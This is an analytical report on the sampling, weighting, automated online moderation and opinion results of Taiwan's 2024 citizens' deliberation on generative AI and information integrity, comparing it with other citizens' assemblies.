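Researchers disagree about how much this matters for conclusions. *Deliberative Citizens*, a study of the climate convention, finds that drawing lots in practice selects motivated volunteers. *France in Miniature* (2025) argues that the convention could claim to resemble the country because it met a set of recruitment specifications. The two findings are compatible, since a group can meet such specifications and still consist of motivated people.

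*Citizens’ Assemblies* (2025), by the British think tank Policy Exchange, compared assemblies with the popular votes that followed them and found that the assemblies predicted the results poorly. It attributes this to both the make-up of the groups and what happens inside them, but the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Members may vote differently from the public because they have spent weekends hearing evidence, and changing minds is part of an assembly's purpose.

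Hoibian and colleagues face the same difficulty. In a 2023 survey, 56 per cent of French adults supported assisted suicide for any adult who freely chose it, whatever their health, but only 22 per cent of the convention's members favoured access without conditions. The evaluators leave open whether this difference came from recruitment or from months of discussion.

To separate the two, researchers can question members before they deliberate and put the same questions to the general public. *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* made this comparison and found the members broadly representative, but somewhat more favourable to climate policy at the start. The bias was modest enough that a majority of the public still supported all but one of the convention's proposals. This is the best evidence that a lottery can produce usable results even when it recruits very few of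 the people it contacts, though the convention recruited by phone and set a quota for education.

Taiwan's organisers gave participants a questionnaire before the discussion, but the ministry's report includes no survey of the general public with the same questions. Without one, nobody can tell how far the volunteers' opinions differed from the public's before the event.

Non-response bias can differ from one question to the next, even though the response rate is the same, and its likely direction is easier to guess for some questions than for others. The invitation was a government text with a link, so people who distrusted the government or feared fraud had good reason to ignore it. The organisers then asked those who had replied how much they trusted the ministry, and the answers were almost certainly connected to the chance of replying. Views on whether platforms should label AI-generated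 images are less closely connected to willingness to open a government link.

The ministry suggested that older people were less interested in the event because of its subject, the knowledge it seemed to require, their level of social engagement and their unfamiliarity with online meetings. These are guesses, but if they are right, the older people who volunteered would differ in the same ways from those who did not. For example, a retired engineer used to video calls can fill a seat reserved for someone over 60 without resembling most people of that age.

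Other organisers try to correct for reluctance before the second draw. Climate Assembly UK sent a fifth of its letters to the most deprived areas because it expected fewer replies from them. Taiwan's organisers could not do this because they used random mobile numbers, which are not tied to an address. In France, the anti-poverty charity ATD Quart Monde helped to find people in hardship among its own members for the end-of-life convention. It also named about ten members of the 2025 convention, according to CESE's *Rapport du Collège des garantes*. These people improved the mix of participants but were not chosen by lottery.

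Organisers can also measure opinions at sign-up. Climate Assembly UK's *The Assembly members* lists concern about climate change among the selection criteria, along with age and education, and the Swiss organisers used political orientation. Taiwan's organisers could have asked about trust in the government or interest in AI on the registration form, then allocated seats to match a national survey.

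Such a draw needs plenty of volunteers of every kind. The Swiss organisers had 20 volunteers for each place, while Taiwan's had about four. Almost a third of Taiwan's volunteers worked in digital industries.

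## How the final group was selected, and whom it resembled

The organisers wanted at least 400 participants from their 1,760 volunteers. In the second draw, which Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs calls stratified random sampling, they matched the group to the population by sex, age and place of residence. The final group was close to the population on all three, but it was far better educated because education was not a selection variable.

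### The rules of the draw

The organisers added a fourth criterion, whether people needed a computer or the internet for their work. According to a government report for 2021, 53.6 per cent of employees did, and the organisers aimed to give such people about that share of the places. This was a sensible precaution, since people who work at a screen all day would find an online event about AI easiest to join.

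The figure covers only people in work, but a cross-section of the country also includes pensioners, students and people who look after a home. Taiwan has roughly 11.5 million workers and nearly 20 million adults, so if 53.6 per cent of workers need a computer, they make up only about 30 per cent of all adults. The target was therefore too high for a group meant to represent everyone, though the organisers missed it by so much that the error hardly mattered.

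The ministry's report does not explain how the organisers carried out the draw, how many volunteers they selected, or how many of those failed to appear. The last two numbers matter because dropping out after the draw is a second round of self-selection, which can unbalance a group that was balanced when drawn. Someone who works in a shop on Saturdays, for example, may register and then be unable to get the afternoon off. According to Liu, 436 of the 447 people who attended stayed throughout and completed the questionnaires before and after the discussion.

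### Twelve groups of practitioners instead of five

The 50 or so digital practitioners in the original plan would have been about a ninth of the participants. The ministry's report calls this plan provisional and says the organisers would adjust the proportions depending on the response and their discussions with the body that commissioned the event. There ended up being 12 groups of practitioners instead of five, and practitioners made up 104 of the 436 people who completed both questionnaires, or 23.8 per cent. Tang gave the number of practitioners as 120, which would equal 12 groups of ten.

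Another passage in the ministry's report still describes the practitioners as about 50 people in five groups, in addition to 436 citizens recruited by text message. That cannot be right, because it would make about 486 participants. The passage was probably left over from the plan.

Practitioners made up almost a third of the volunteers, but the second draw reduced their share. About 18 per cent of the practitioners who volunteered were among the 436, compared with 28 per cent of the other volunteers. Practitioners' share of the places was still more than twice what the organisers had first intended.

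Inviting practitioners was reasonable, since they know things about platforms that other people do not, and separate groups kept them from dominating the general citizens' discussions. But the ministry combined their answers with everyone else's in a single percentage, which can distort the result. Suppose practitioners are 5 per cent of adults and 10 points more favourable to some proposal than other people (both figures are invented). Giving them 23.8 per cent of the answers would then raise measured support by about two points. That is a small error beside a majority of 85 per cent, but it is as large as some of the changes in opinion that the ministry reported. The ministry could have avoided this problem by reporting results for the other 332 participants separately.

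### The participants beside the population

The table compares the ministry's figures for the 436 with official population figures. The population figures for sex and region come from the National Development Council's *Urban and Regional Development Statistics* (2024) and cover people of all ages at the end of 2023. The population figures for education come from the Interior Ministry, as reported by the Taipei Times, and cover people aged 15 and over at the end of 2025.

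| | Participants (%) | Population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 51.2 | 49.3 |
| Women | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Aged 19–39 | 34.3 | about 70 together with the next band |
| Aged 40–59 | 36.3 | see above |
| Aged 60 and over | 29.4 | about 30 |
| North | 47.5 | 45.8 |
| Centre | 23.8 | 24.6 |
| South | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| East | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Kinmen and Matsu | 0 | 0.7 |
| Graduate degree | 34.7 | 9.2 |
| College or university, no graduate degree | 53.6 | 42.2 |
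| No college education | 11.7 | 48.6 |
| Needs a computer or the internet for work | 92.7 | 53.6 (employees only, 2021) |
| Digital practitioner | 23.8 | no comparable figure |

The population's age figures are estimates, because the Council uses different age bands. It counted 4.3 million people aged 65 and over. Including the roughly 1.6 million aged 60 to 64, people aged 60 and over make up about 30 per cent of residents aged 19 and over.

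Older people's share of the group therefore almost exactly matched their share of the population. They were the smallest of the three age groups at the event, but they are also the smallest in the population, and the organisers had allotted places by age. This undermines the ministry's suggestion, based on their small number, that older people were less interested in the event. Only the ages of all 1,760 volunteers could show who was interested.

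The ministry's counts of 233 men and 213 women add up to 446 people instead of 436. The percentages beside them would fit 223 men, so the simplest explanation is a misprint, but the age figures suggest another. No whole number of people out of 436 comes to 34.3 or 36.3 per cent, whereas 153, 162 and 131 people out of 446 match all three age shares. The ministry may have calculated some shares for 446 people and others for 436, or it may have published weighted percentages. Ten extra people could change any share by only about two percentage points, so the comparison with the population still holds.

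The regional match is as close as could be expected from a perfect random sample, except for Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of islands off the coast of China with about 158,000 registered residents. The organisers drew volunteers from the islands, but none took part. A random sample of 436 would contain about three islanders on average and none about one time in 20, so their absence proves little about the method. But it means that a discussion partly about manipulated information included no opinions from the part of Taiwan nearest to China.

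The assembly's education levels differed from the population's by more than chance can explain. A random sample of 436 would contain about 224 people with a college education, give or take about 20, but the assembly had about 385. People with graduate degrees had almost four times their proportional share of the places, and people with no college education had about a quarter of theirs. Unlike the assembly's figures, the Interior Ministry's include 15- to 18-year-olds, who are too young to have a degree, but leaving them out would raise the population's college-educated share by only about two points.

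The 104 practitioners do not account for the high share of participants who had been to college. Even if all 104 had been to college, about 85 per cent of the other participants would have been too. The ministry's lowest education category does not mention people who left school after the primary years, who are 8.2 per cent of the population. A group that matched the population would have included about 36 of them.

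The group matched the population well on age, but the places reserved for older people went largely to an educated minority of their generation. Only 11.7 per cent of the participants had no college education, and 29.4 per cent were 60 or over. Even if everyone without a college education had been 60 or over, six in ten of that age group would still have had one, and the true proportion was probably higher. In Taiwan as a whole, older people are much less likely than younger people to have been to college.

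The figure for computer use at work is harder to interpret. The target implied about 202 participants who did not need a computer or the internet for work, but the assembly had 32. The presence of practitioners again accounts for little of the difference. Even if all of them needed a computer or the internet for work, so did 300 of the other 332 participants, or 90 per cent. Perhaps few people who needed neither volunteered, or those selected did not turn up.

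Some participants may also have understood the question loosely. At least three-quarters of the over-60s must have said they needed a computer or the internet for work, although many people that age have retired. A pensioner who uses a computer every day could have answered yes. The 92.7 per cent may therefore overstate how many participants had office jobs, but it is not evidence that the group matched the population by occupation.

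### What weighting can repair

After the event, the organisers weighted the answers using raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, which corrects one trait at a time. Women were 48.8 per cent of the participants and are 50.7 per cent of the population, so each woman's answer would first count as 1.04 answers and each man's as 0.96. The program then adjusts the weights so that the age groups match the population's. This slightly disturbs the balance between the sexes, so the program repeats the adjustments for sex, age and region until all the totals match at once.

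Raking requires only the population total for each trait, not for combinations of traits such as women over 60 living in the east. This is useful when a sample has very few people with a given combination. But raking cannot represent a group that is absent from the sample, so the organisers planned to divide the weight of the islands of Kinmen and Matsu among the other four regions where necessary.

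The organisers then used chi-square tests to check that the weighted sample did not differ significantly from the population by sex, age or region. A chi-square test measures whether the gaps between observed and expected numbers are larger than chance would produce. The weighted sample was almost certain to pass, because raking forces its totals for those three traits to match the population's. Passing shows that the calculation worked, but not whether the sample resembled the population in traits the organisers left out.

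Since the group closely matched the population on the three chosen traits, the weights must have been close to one and can't have changed the results much. Weighting by education would have meant much larger adjustments, with each participant without a college education counting about 4.2 times and each with a graduate degree about 0.27 times.

Such large weights have a price. The opinions of 49 per cent of the population would have rested on about 51 participants, and a few unusual people among them could have shifted the national result. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the size of an unweighted random sample that would be equally precise:

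effective size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

With equal weights, the formula gives the actual number of participants, which was 436. With the weights for education, it would have given about 184. Organisers therefore try to balance the group before the event and use weights only to correct the remaining imbalance. Balancing the group first also matters in a deliberative event because weights change how answers are counted afterwards but cannot bring the experience of absent people into the conversation.

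Under the non-response formula, even heavy weighting removes only the bias associated with the traits it uses. A participant without a college education had still opened a link in a government text, filled in a form and spent a Saturday afternoon discussing AI. Counting that person four times does not make the answers more typical of people who ignored the text.

### Why the usual margin of error is too small

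A newspaper reporting a poll of 436 people in which 85 per cent supported a proposal would probably give a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. The formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

where s is the share in favour and n is the number of people. For 0.85 and 436, the square root is about 0.017, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.034. If researchers drew a great many random samples of this size, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 3.4 points of the truth.

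The formula assumes a random sample, but the volunteers were not one. Weighting by education would give an effective sample of 184 and raise the margin to 5.2 points. That margin still would not account for any difference between volunteers and other people with the same education.

A smaller complication is that people who talk in the same group tend to influence one another, so ten answers from one group after the discussion contain less information than ten answers from strangers. Answers given before the discussion do not have this problem. Researchers allow for the influence by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ (rho) measures how alike the members' answers are. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.05, a modest value invented for illustration, the margin at 85 per cent support grows from 3.4 to 4.0 points.

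### Was the group "statistically representative"?

Tang has claimed more for the group than the ministry's figures support. In one account, Tang said that the 447 people matched the population in sex, education, place of residence and occupation. This is right about sex and residence but wrong by a wide margin about education, and the figures on digital work and computer use contradict it on occupation. In a 2025 version, Tang listed sex, occupation and residence but not education. Elsewhere Tang called the group "statistically the same as the wider polity", without listing any characteristics.

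The claim about occupation may have begun as a loose description of the plan. In the meeting with British officials published by SayIt, one of the Taiwanese presenters listed occupation among the selection variables, along with sex and residence. The ministry's report has no such variable, but it has the target for computer use at work, a rough substitute that someone summarising the plan could fairly have called "occupation". The mistake was to keep describing the intended group after the ministry had counted the actual one.

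Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has also described the group in different ways. In one announcement it referred to 450 "everyday citizens", but in a later press release it described the 450 as experts, scholars, citizens, communities and digital professionals. The second description is less flattering to the lottery but more accurate, since nearly a quarter of the group worked in digital industries.

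Tang still has a reasonable case for calling the group representative. In ordinary speech, the word describes a group that an organiser has matched to the census on a few basic traits, as this one was. The group was also much closer to a cross-section than the volunteers at the ministry's 2023 workshops. A pensioner in the south and a young woman in Taipei had similar chances of receiving the text if each had one phone, which an open call can't ensure.

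The comparison with polls is also fairer than it may seem. Telephone pollsters fail to reach most people they call, and many online polls use panels of people who signed up to answer surveys for money, so a random draw of mobile numbers is a good start by comparison. Pollsters also match or weight their samples to the population, much as Taiwan's organisers did.

The best pollsters also contact people several times, publish response rates and weight by education. American pollsters learned the importance of weighting by education in 2016, when many state polls included too many college graduates, did not correct for it and underestimated support for Donald Trump. A careful pollster would also keep the questionnaire closed to people outside the sample, whereas the volunteer on Cofacts found the lottery's registration form linked from a public page. The lottery's sampling was about as rigorous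 as an ordinary poll's, so Tang's "if not more rigorous" goes too far.

Tang's main argument to the British officials was that a large majority in the group meant support in the country, and this holds up better than the claims about demographics. Suppose that 85 per cent of participants supported a proposal and that those without a college education were 20 points less favourable than the rest (an invented gap). Correcting the balance of education would lower support to about 78 per cent. Corrected support would fall below half only if practically every participant without a college education had opposed the proposal. The surplus of graduates alone is therefore very unlikely to have produced such a large majority, although it could have produced one of 55 per cent.

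This defence works for proposals such as labelling AI-generated images, which no large group has an obvious reason to oppose. It works less well for questions about trust in the ministry, because correcting for education would not bring in the people who ignored the text because they distrusted the government.

### What a better selection algorithm could have changed

Computer scientists have worked on the second draw since about 2020, and their methods are free for organisers to use. Matching a group by two sexes, three age bands, five regions and three levels of education involves 90 possible combinations. With 436 places, that leaves fewer than five for each, and many combinations will have no volunteers. Organisers therefore usually set a separate quota for each trait and use a computer to search for a group that meets them all.

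Many different groups may meet the quotas, and the way the computer picks one affects each volunteer's chances. For example, one young man, one older woman, three young women and three older men might volunteer for two places. The quotas require one man and one woman, and one person under 40 and one over. The young man can serve only with the older woman, because any other partner would break a quota. Any of the three young women can serve with any of the three older men, which gives nine more valid pairs. If the computer picks one of the ten valid pairs at random, the young man and the older woman each have a 10 per cent chance, while everyone else has a 30 per cent chance.

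The organiser can avoid this unfairness by giving the first pair a 25 per cent chance and dividing the other 75 per cent equally among the nine remaining pairs. Every volunteer then has a 25 per cent chance, and whichever pair wins still meets the quotas.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) does the same for real assemblies, where there are far too many valid groups to list. One of its algorithms, Leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. It builds a collection of valid groups, calculates how likely each should be to be chosen, and adds more groups as long as they make the volunteers' chances fairer. On data from ten assemblies, Leximin gave volunteers much more equal chances than an earlier method did, and organisers had already used it for more than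 40 assemblies.

Leximin would have treated Taiwan's volunteers more fairly, but with the ministry's quotas it would not have made the group less educated. Leximin selects only from people who volunteered, so if most volunteers in every age group and region were graduates, giving them all equal chances would have produced another group made up mostly of graduates.

An earlier paper by Flanigan and colleagues, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), addresses that problem by aiming to give every member of the population an equal chance of selection, measured from before invitations go out. Its algorithm first estimates how likely each volunteer was to come forward, by comparing volunteers' traits with a survey of the general population. It then favours volunteers from groups that rarely reply. If graduates are four times as likely to volunteer as other people,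 each non-graduate volunteer gets four times a graduate's chance in the second draw, so the two differences cancel out. Flanigan and colleagues tested the method on data from Climate Assembly UK.

To balance the group by education, Taiwan's organisers would have needed to ask about it on the registration form and use the answers in the draw. Even then, the algorithm could not have selected people who would never volunteer.

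Two papers address problems that Taiwan's organisers met. *Alternates, Assemble!* (2025), by Assos, Baharav, Flanigan and Procaccia, uses records of earlier assemblies to estimate who is likely to drop out, and picks reserves to keep the group balanced when they do. A few reserves from Kinmen and Matsu might have put an islander in the discussion. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), by Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, reduces the final choice to a numbered list of valid groups, so organisers can publish the list and draw the winning number in public. This would have given some support to the ministry's description of its sampling as "publicly transparent".

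Taiwan's pool of 1,760 volunteers may have included too few people without a college education for any algorithm to select a group that matched the population. The ministry did not publish the volunteers' education, but if it was like the participants', about 206 of them had not been to college. A matching group of 436 would have needed 212, so the organisers would have fallen just short even if all 206 had been selected and had attended.

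The organisers could have chosen a smaller group. For 200 places, they would have needed 97 people without a college education, or 47 per cent of the volunteers in that category, but only about 18 of the roughly 610 volunteers with graduate degrees, or 3 per cent. To keep 436 places and still have two volunteers for each place reserved for people without a college education, they would have had to send about 410,000 texts instead of 200,000, assuming the same response rate.

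## How 44 groups deliberated online in one afternoon

No human chaired the 44 discussion groups. Software kept time, managed the order of speakers and prompted people who had gone quiet.

### What participants saw before they spoke

The briefing manual introduced generative AI and information integrity and set out the arguments on each proposal. The seven experts who advised on it also suggested people who could answer the public's questions on the day. The two introductory videos, each about four and a half minutes long, played before the group discussions. They explained that generative AI makes convincing falsehoods easy to produce, but that people can also use AI to trace where information came from and check it.

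This framing favoured technical solutions. Three of the four questions were about how platforms should use AI, which assumes that they should. The manual included arguments against each proposal, which may have left room for doubt, but a participant who preferred human fact-checkers had to challenge the question's premise.

### The afternoon, step by step

Participants joined through a web browser. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who helped to build the Stanford platform, describe its usual procedure in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. The software assigns people to video rooms at random as they arrive, because organisers can't predict how many will turn up. It explains the controls and has everyone introduce themselves. After a video and a spoken prompt, the group starts on its first topic, with the main arguments on screen.

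In Taiwan, each group discussed two of the four topics in each of two sessions. A group normally gets 15 minutes on the platform to choose its two questions for the experts. Each member can submit one question, and the members then rank the submissions, suggest improvements to the wording and vote for the final two. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person ranks it. A question that most people rank second can therefore beat one that a few people rank first and the rest rank low.

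The two sessions together lasted two hours, according to Gelauff and colleagues. One round of choosing questions would have taken 15 minutes, the videos nine, and spoken instructions about five per session. That leaves roughly 85 minutes for the four topics, or less if both sessions ended with a round of choosing questions. In a group of ten, that is eight or nine minutes of speaking time per person. The ministry's questionnaire covered 17 proposals, so a group that took them in turn would have had about five minutes for each.

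The platform's records list 468 people and 60 rooms, while the ministry's list 447 people and 44 groups. The 468 includes everyone assigned to a room, even those who left early, and may count people twice if they logged in under two names. The 60 probably includes rooms that stayed empty. The same records list 132 rooms for a 2021 American poll on climate and energy, whereas *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by James Fishkin (who devised deliberative polling) and colleagues, reports 104 groups.

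According to the records, participants spent a total of 582 hours in the rooms. If 447 people had attended for two full hours, the total would have been 894. Either the average participant spent only about 78 minutes in a group, or the records are incomplete. The second explanation is plausible because the records include only 56 hours of scheduled room time, and 44 groups would have needed 88. Dividing 582 by 56 gives 10.4 people per room, which supports the ministry's figure for group size.

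After the group discussions, experts in fields such as computer science, AI law and communication answered questions in a plenary session. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave their number as ten in its press release but eight in its later official report. With two questions from each group, the panel could have received 88, too many to answer in an afternoon.

The ministry grouped the questions into ten concerns. Participants wanted to know how Taiwan could enforce fines against foreign companies, and whether the fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules. They also asked how officials could judge whether content was true without suppressing free speech. Nearly all ten were about what the government should do, although most of the agenda was about how platforms should use AI.

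The ministry describes only one plenary, held after the groups had met, so participants seem to have completed the closing questionnaire without discussing the experts' answers in their groups. Stanford's in-person polls instead alternate between small groups and plenaries over several days.

The experts also summed up what the public had agreed on. The ministry announced three points of consensus: better rules for overseeing AI, stronger tools for analysing and identifying information, and a system for evaluating platforms. A report for Taiwan's Central News Agency, 潘 (2024), *數位部辦線上公民審議大會 3共識出爐研訂AI監管機制*, attributes all three to the experts present. Neither the press release nor the official report mentions participants voting on these summaries.

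### What the automated moderator did

The Stanford software keeps participants muted until they ask to speak. By default, a turn lasts 45 seconds, and anyone else who wants to speak joins a queue that the whole group can see. A participant with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds, and the speaker's clock stops during the interruption.

If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole group. It also privately prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes, sometimes suggesting the argument the group has discussed least. In a group of ten taking 45-second turns, a full round lasts seven and a half minutes, so even people who speak as often as everyone else can expect some prompts.

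Any group member can call a private vote on whether to move on from a topic. The vote passes if at least two people, and more than half of those who respond, are in favour. If the group keeps talking, the software ends the topic once it has run 20 per cent over its allotted time. The last topic gets no extra time.

Speech recognition produces a live transcript, which the software checks for abusive language. If it detects possible abuse, it asks the other group members for their view and passes the result to human staff, who can message, mute or remove participants. Staff can also watch a room unseen and help with technical problems. The ministry's report confirms that the Taiwanese event used timed turns, a speaking order, prompts, transcripts and protection against inappropriate language, but it does not give the exact settings.

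The software does not summarise the discussion, correct false statements or press the group to agree. Stanford's human moderators follow the same rules. A participant's mistake could therefore go uncorrected unless another member pointed it out or the correct information appeared in the arguments on screen.

### The difference between moderating and summarising

In the meeting published by SayIt, a Taiwanese official described the moderator as an "AI robot" that led each group as its "table head". Most of the moderator's work, such as managing queues, timers and votes, requires only ordinary software. AI helps to transcribe speech, spot abuse and track which arguments the group has covered. Fishkin and colleagues call the platform "AI-assisted" because the participants decide for themselves when they have discussed a proposal enough.

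Tang's ministry was interested in using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise hours of conversation. It was working with the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit organisation, on Talk to the City, a tool that finds clusters of opinion in transcripts and identifies statements that might bridge those clusters. Tang at first described it to the British officials as the stage after the Stanford discussion. Later in the meeting, Tang said that the ministry had not used the tool to draft its anti-fraud law. Staff had relied on "old-fashioned reading" of the output from Stanford's platform, and planned to use Talk to the City to help people revisit the discussion afterwards.

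Tang's later accounts blur this distinction. In a speech published by SayIt, Tang said that small language models had combined ideas from 45 rooms. The ministry counted 44 groups, and its report doesn't describe using language models to combine their ideas. The confusion may have come from the 2023 round, for which the AI Objectives Institute produced an interactive report, as the Ministry of Digital Affairs noted at the time.

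Groups sent questions to the experts, and the software chose the questions by adding up rankings. The platform does not require participants to convince everyone at their table, although Tang said in another account that they had to convince the nine others before an idea could "bubble up". Deliberative polls avoid asking groups to reach a consensus because people might hide their doubts to please the others.

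Software may still have helped to reduce the groups' questions to ten concerns. The Stanford platform now includes a tool that clusters similar questions and can use AI to write a representative question for each cluster. The ministry did not say whether the organisers used a similar tool or had people sort the questions by hand.

### Does automated moderation match human moderation?

The best evidence comes from Finland, where researchers invited a random sample of 30,000 Finns to a deliberative poll on drug policy and fuel taxes in November 2023. Of those invited, 671 took part. Siu and Vento, two of the researchers, write that they randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on a platform with an automated moderator. Because the assignment was random, differences between the settings could not be due to different kinds of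 people choosing each one.

Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings, towards a more liberal drug policy and more sustainable fuel pricing. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament* that participants also rated the experience similarly. The trial was too small to rule out slight differences. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 224 people, and chance alone could make support for a proposal differ by about nine percentage points between two of them.

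The Finnish trial supports replacing the human moderator with software, but because the event lasted a weekend, it cannot show that two hours of discussion work as well as two days. A randomised trial in Nepal used a single 90-minute session, which is closer to the length of Taiwan's. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held there too, although participants on the platform could hear but not see one another.

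Other studies are narrower. The platform's developers compared ratings from an early online event in Japan with those from an in-person poll on a similar subject. Participants in both were about equally satisfied, but different people attended the two events, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Fishkin and colleagues studied 962 Americans who discussed climate policy on the platform and 661 who only answered the questionnaires. Those who took part in the discussions changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 proposals. This shows that the event as a whole had an effect, but not how much of that effect was due to the moderator.

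In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff and Dindukurthi (2024) checked whether people had something useful to say after a private prompt to speak. They had a language model score contributions from 1 to 5 for qualities such as justification and novelty. The model's scores were closer to the average human judgement than individual human raters' scores were. Contributions that followed a prompt scored about as well as the others, so the prompts appear to have brought out more ideas without lowering their quality.

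A more active moderator might do better. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that joined ten-minute text discussions and raised missing arguments. In two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, the bot widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was AI. The Stanford platform's prompts serve a similar purpose, but a participant has to raise the argument.

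Stanford researchers took part in most of this work, including both trials that compared online and in-person discussion, though Finnish universities ran the larger trial. Nobody made such a comparison in Taiwan. The platform recorded how long each person spoke, but the ministry published only participants' impressions, so the published results do not show whether graduates or digital practitioners talked more than others.

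### How participants rated the event

Participants scored the event from 0 to 10 in the closing questionnaire. The table shows some of the average scores from the official report by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| The platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part | 8.47 |
| Members took part relatively equally | 8.12 |
| Briefing manual | 8.00 |
| Plenary with experts | 8.00 |
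| Event as a whole | 8.00 |
| Learned from people with different opinions and experiences | 7.62 |
| The platform ensured that the group considered opposing views | 7.56 |
| The group covered the important aspects of the topics | 7.04 |
| Group discussions | 7.01 |

Participants were happier with the fairness of the discussion than with its content. The software had given them equal chances to speak, but they rated the group discussions one point below the manual and the plenary, probably because they had too little time. It is hard to pursue a disagreement in 45-second turns in a queue. The trials in Finland and Nepal suggest that a human moderator would not have made much difference.

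The scores are also probably a little too high, because they come from volunteers who stayed to the end, and people who enjoy such events are more likely to volunteer and to stay. The score of 9.52 for understanding the challenges facing AI development looks like a mistake, since the two other questions about understanding scored about 7.6.

### One afternoon online against several weekends in person

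Many citizens' assemblies last far longer than an afternoon. In Warsaw, 65 people spent two weekends in May and June 2024 discussing food policy, according to REAL DEAL's *Citizens' Assembly on Food Policy* (2025). A global assembly on food systems described by Democracy Without Borders gave its 105 members 42 hours. Taiwan scheduled two hours of group discussion, in addition to the plenary.

With that much time, members can question witnesses at length, ask for more evidence and write their own recommendations instead of reacting to prepared options.

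Meeting online also removes the conversations over coffee and lunch in which people get to know one another. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not been able to reproduce these conversations on their platform. Tang told the British officials that face-to-face discussion produces more nuance, but that arguments are much less likely to escalate online.

The greatest benefit of the online format was that it made taking part easier. A lottery that covers the whole country will pick people who live hours from any venue, and a parent or carer can spare an afternoon more easily than a weekend away. Tang said that some older participants felt "quite liberated" because they did not have to travel to Taipei or Tainan, and that the format helped people with limited mobility. The ministry also avoided the cost of venues, travel and trained moderators.

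Taking part online is harder for people who lack a reliable connection, a quiet room or the confidence to use an unfamiliar website. Tang argued that this mattered less for a discussion of online harms, because the people affected were already online. Tang accepted that a consultation on the rights of people over 80 might need a different approach. The argument is fair for scam advertisements but weaker for false information about elections, which affects people whether or not they use the internet.

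The platform's live captions let deaf participants follow a discussion, but did not let them join in by signing to people who did not know sign language. Tang acknowledged that online deliberation needed sign-language interpreters and said the ministry was working on ways to provide interpretation remotely. The official report does not mention any interpreters at the March event.

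## What participants thought before and after

Support for most of the 17 policy proposals was very high before the discussions and slightly lower afterwards.

### How the organisers measured opinion

Participants answered every question outside a short knowledge quiz on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 as the most favourable answer. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs counted scores of 6 to 10 as agreement, 5 as neutral and 0 to 4 as disagreement. A drop from 10 to 6 therefore left the published percentage in agreement unchanged, while a drop from 6 to 5 lowered it. The ministry did not say how many people outside each majority were neutral and how many were opposed.

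The results cover the 436 people who answered both times, so a change cannot be due to different people answering. The organisers analysed the changes with a paired t-test, which compares each person's second score with the same person's first:

t = d̄ ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here d̄ is the average change, s is the standard deviation of the changes (a measure of how much they vary from person to person) and n is the number of people. In a group of this size, t would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance alone only about one time in 20.

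The ministry gave average scores for one proposal, adding information integrity to the tests at its AI evaluation centre. The average rose from 8.14 to 8.19, which the ministry called a slight increase in support. Chance could easily have produced this rise. If the changes had a standard deviation of two points (assumed for illustration), t would be about 0.5. For the other proposals, the ministry published percentages without statistical test results.

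The margin of error for a change in a percentage depends on how many participants moved from 5 or below to 6 or above, or the reverse. If 15 per cent did (again an invented figure), the margin for the net change would be about 3.6 points. Chance could then explain a fall of 3.2 points, but a fall of 6.9 would be well outside the margin. The true margin is probably somewhat wider because members of the same group influence one another.

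The larger problem is that the organisers had no control group of similar people who answered both questionnaires without taking part. The American climate study by Fishkin and colleagues had one. In Taiwan, a change in answers could have come from the discussion, the briefing manual or the experts, but also from seeing the questions a second time or being tired at the end of a long afternoon.

### Support for the 17 proposals

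The table lists all the proposals in the ministry's report. Subtracting each published change from the final figure gives the "before" column.

| Proposal | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5 | 85.3 | −3.2 |
| The government bears primary responsibility | 87.2 | 86.2 | −1.0 |
| The government imposes heavy fines on platforms that harm information integrity through AI | 89.9 | 85.5 | −4.4 |
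| The government suspends offending AI systems until they are reviewed and corrected | 90.4 | 83.5 | −6.9 |
| Platforms adopt new technology to detect AI-made content | about 86 | about 89 | +2.6 |
| Platforms make users label or watermark AI-made content | 92.2 | 89.7 | −2.5 |
| Platforms detect and label AI-made content automatically | 92.8 | 88.4 | −4.4 |
| Platforms send corrections to users who have seen misinformation | 88.8 | 82.1 | −6.7 |
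| Platforms offer training to users who often see misinformation | not published | 75.0 | not published |
| The evaluation centre tests language models for information integrity | not published | 87.9 | not published |
| Platforms' generative AI draws on diverse sources | 92.8 | 90.1 | −2.7 |
| Platforms' generative AI relies mainly on internationally accredited sources | 86.6 | 83.7 | −2.9 |
| Platforms temporarily suspend users who seriously violate the standards | 91.8 | 86.9 | −4.9 |
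| Platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1 | 55.6 | −27.5 |
| Platforms show users how to recognise sources and AI-made content | 92.0 | 82.7 | −9.3 |
| Platforms make it easy to report content and to appeal | 90.3 | 81.9 | −8.4 |
| An independent citizens' group oversees fact-checking | 83.7 | 79.4 | −4.3 |

Support fell for 14 of the 15 proposals with a published change. A Japanese commentary, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している* ("Calls for platforms to take responsibility fell in Taiwan's March 2024 deliberation"), used the ministry's figures to point this out. It concluded that participants' demands on platforms had become milder, although every proposal kept a majority.

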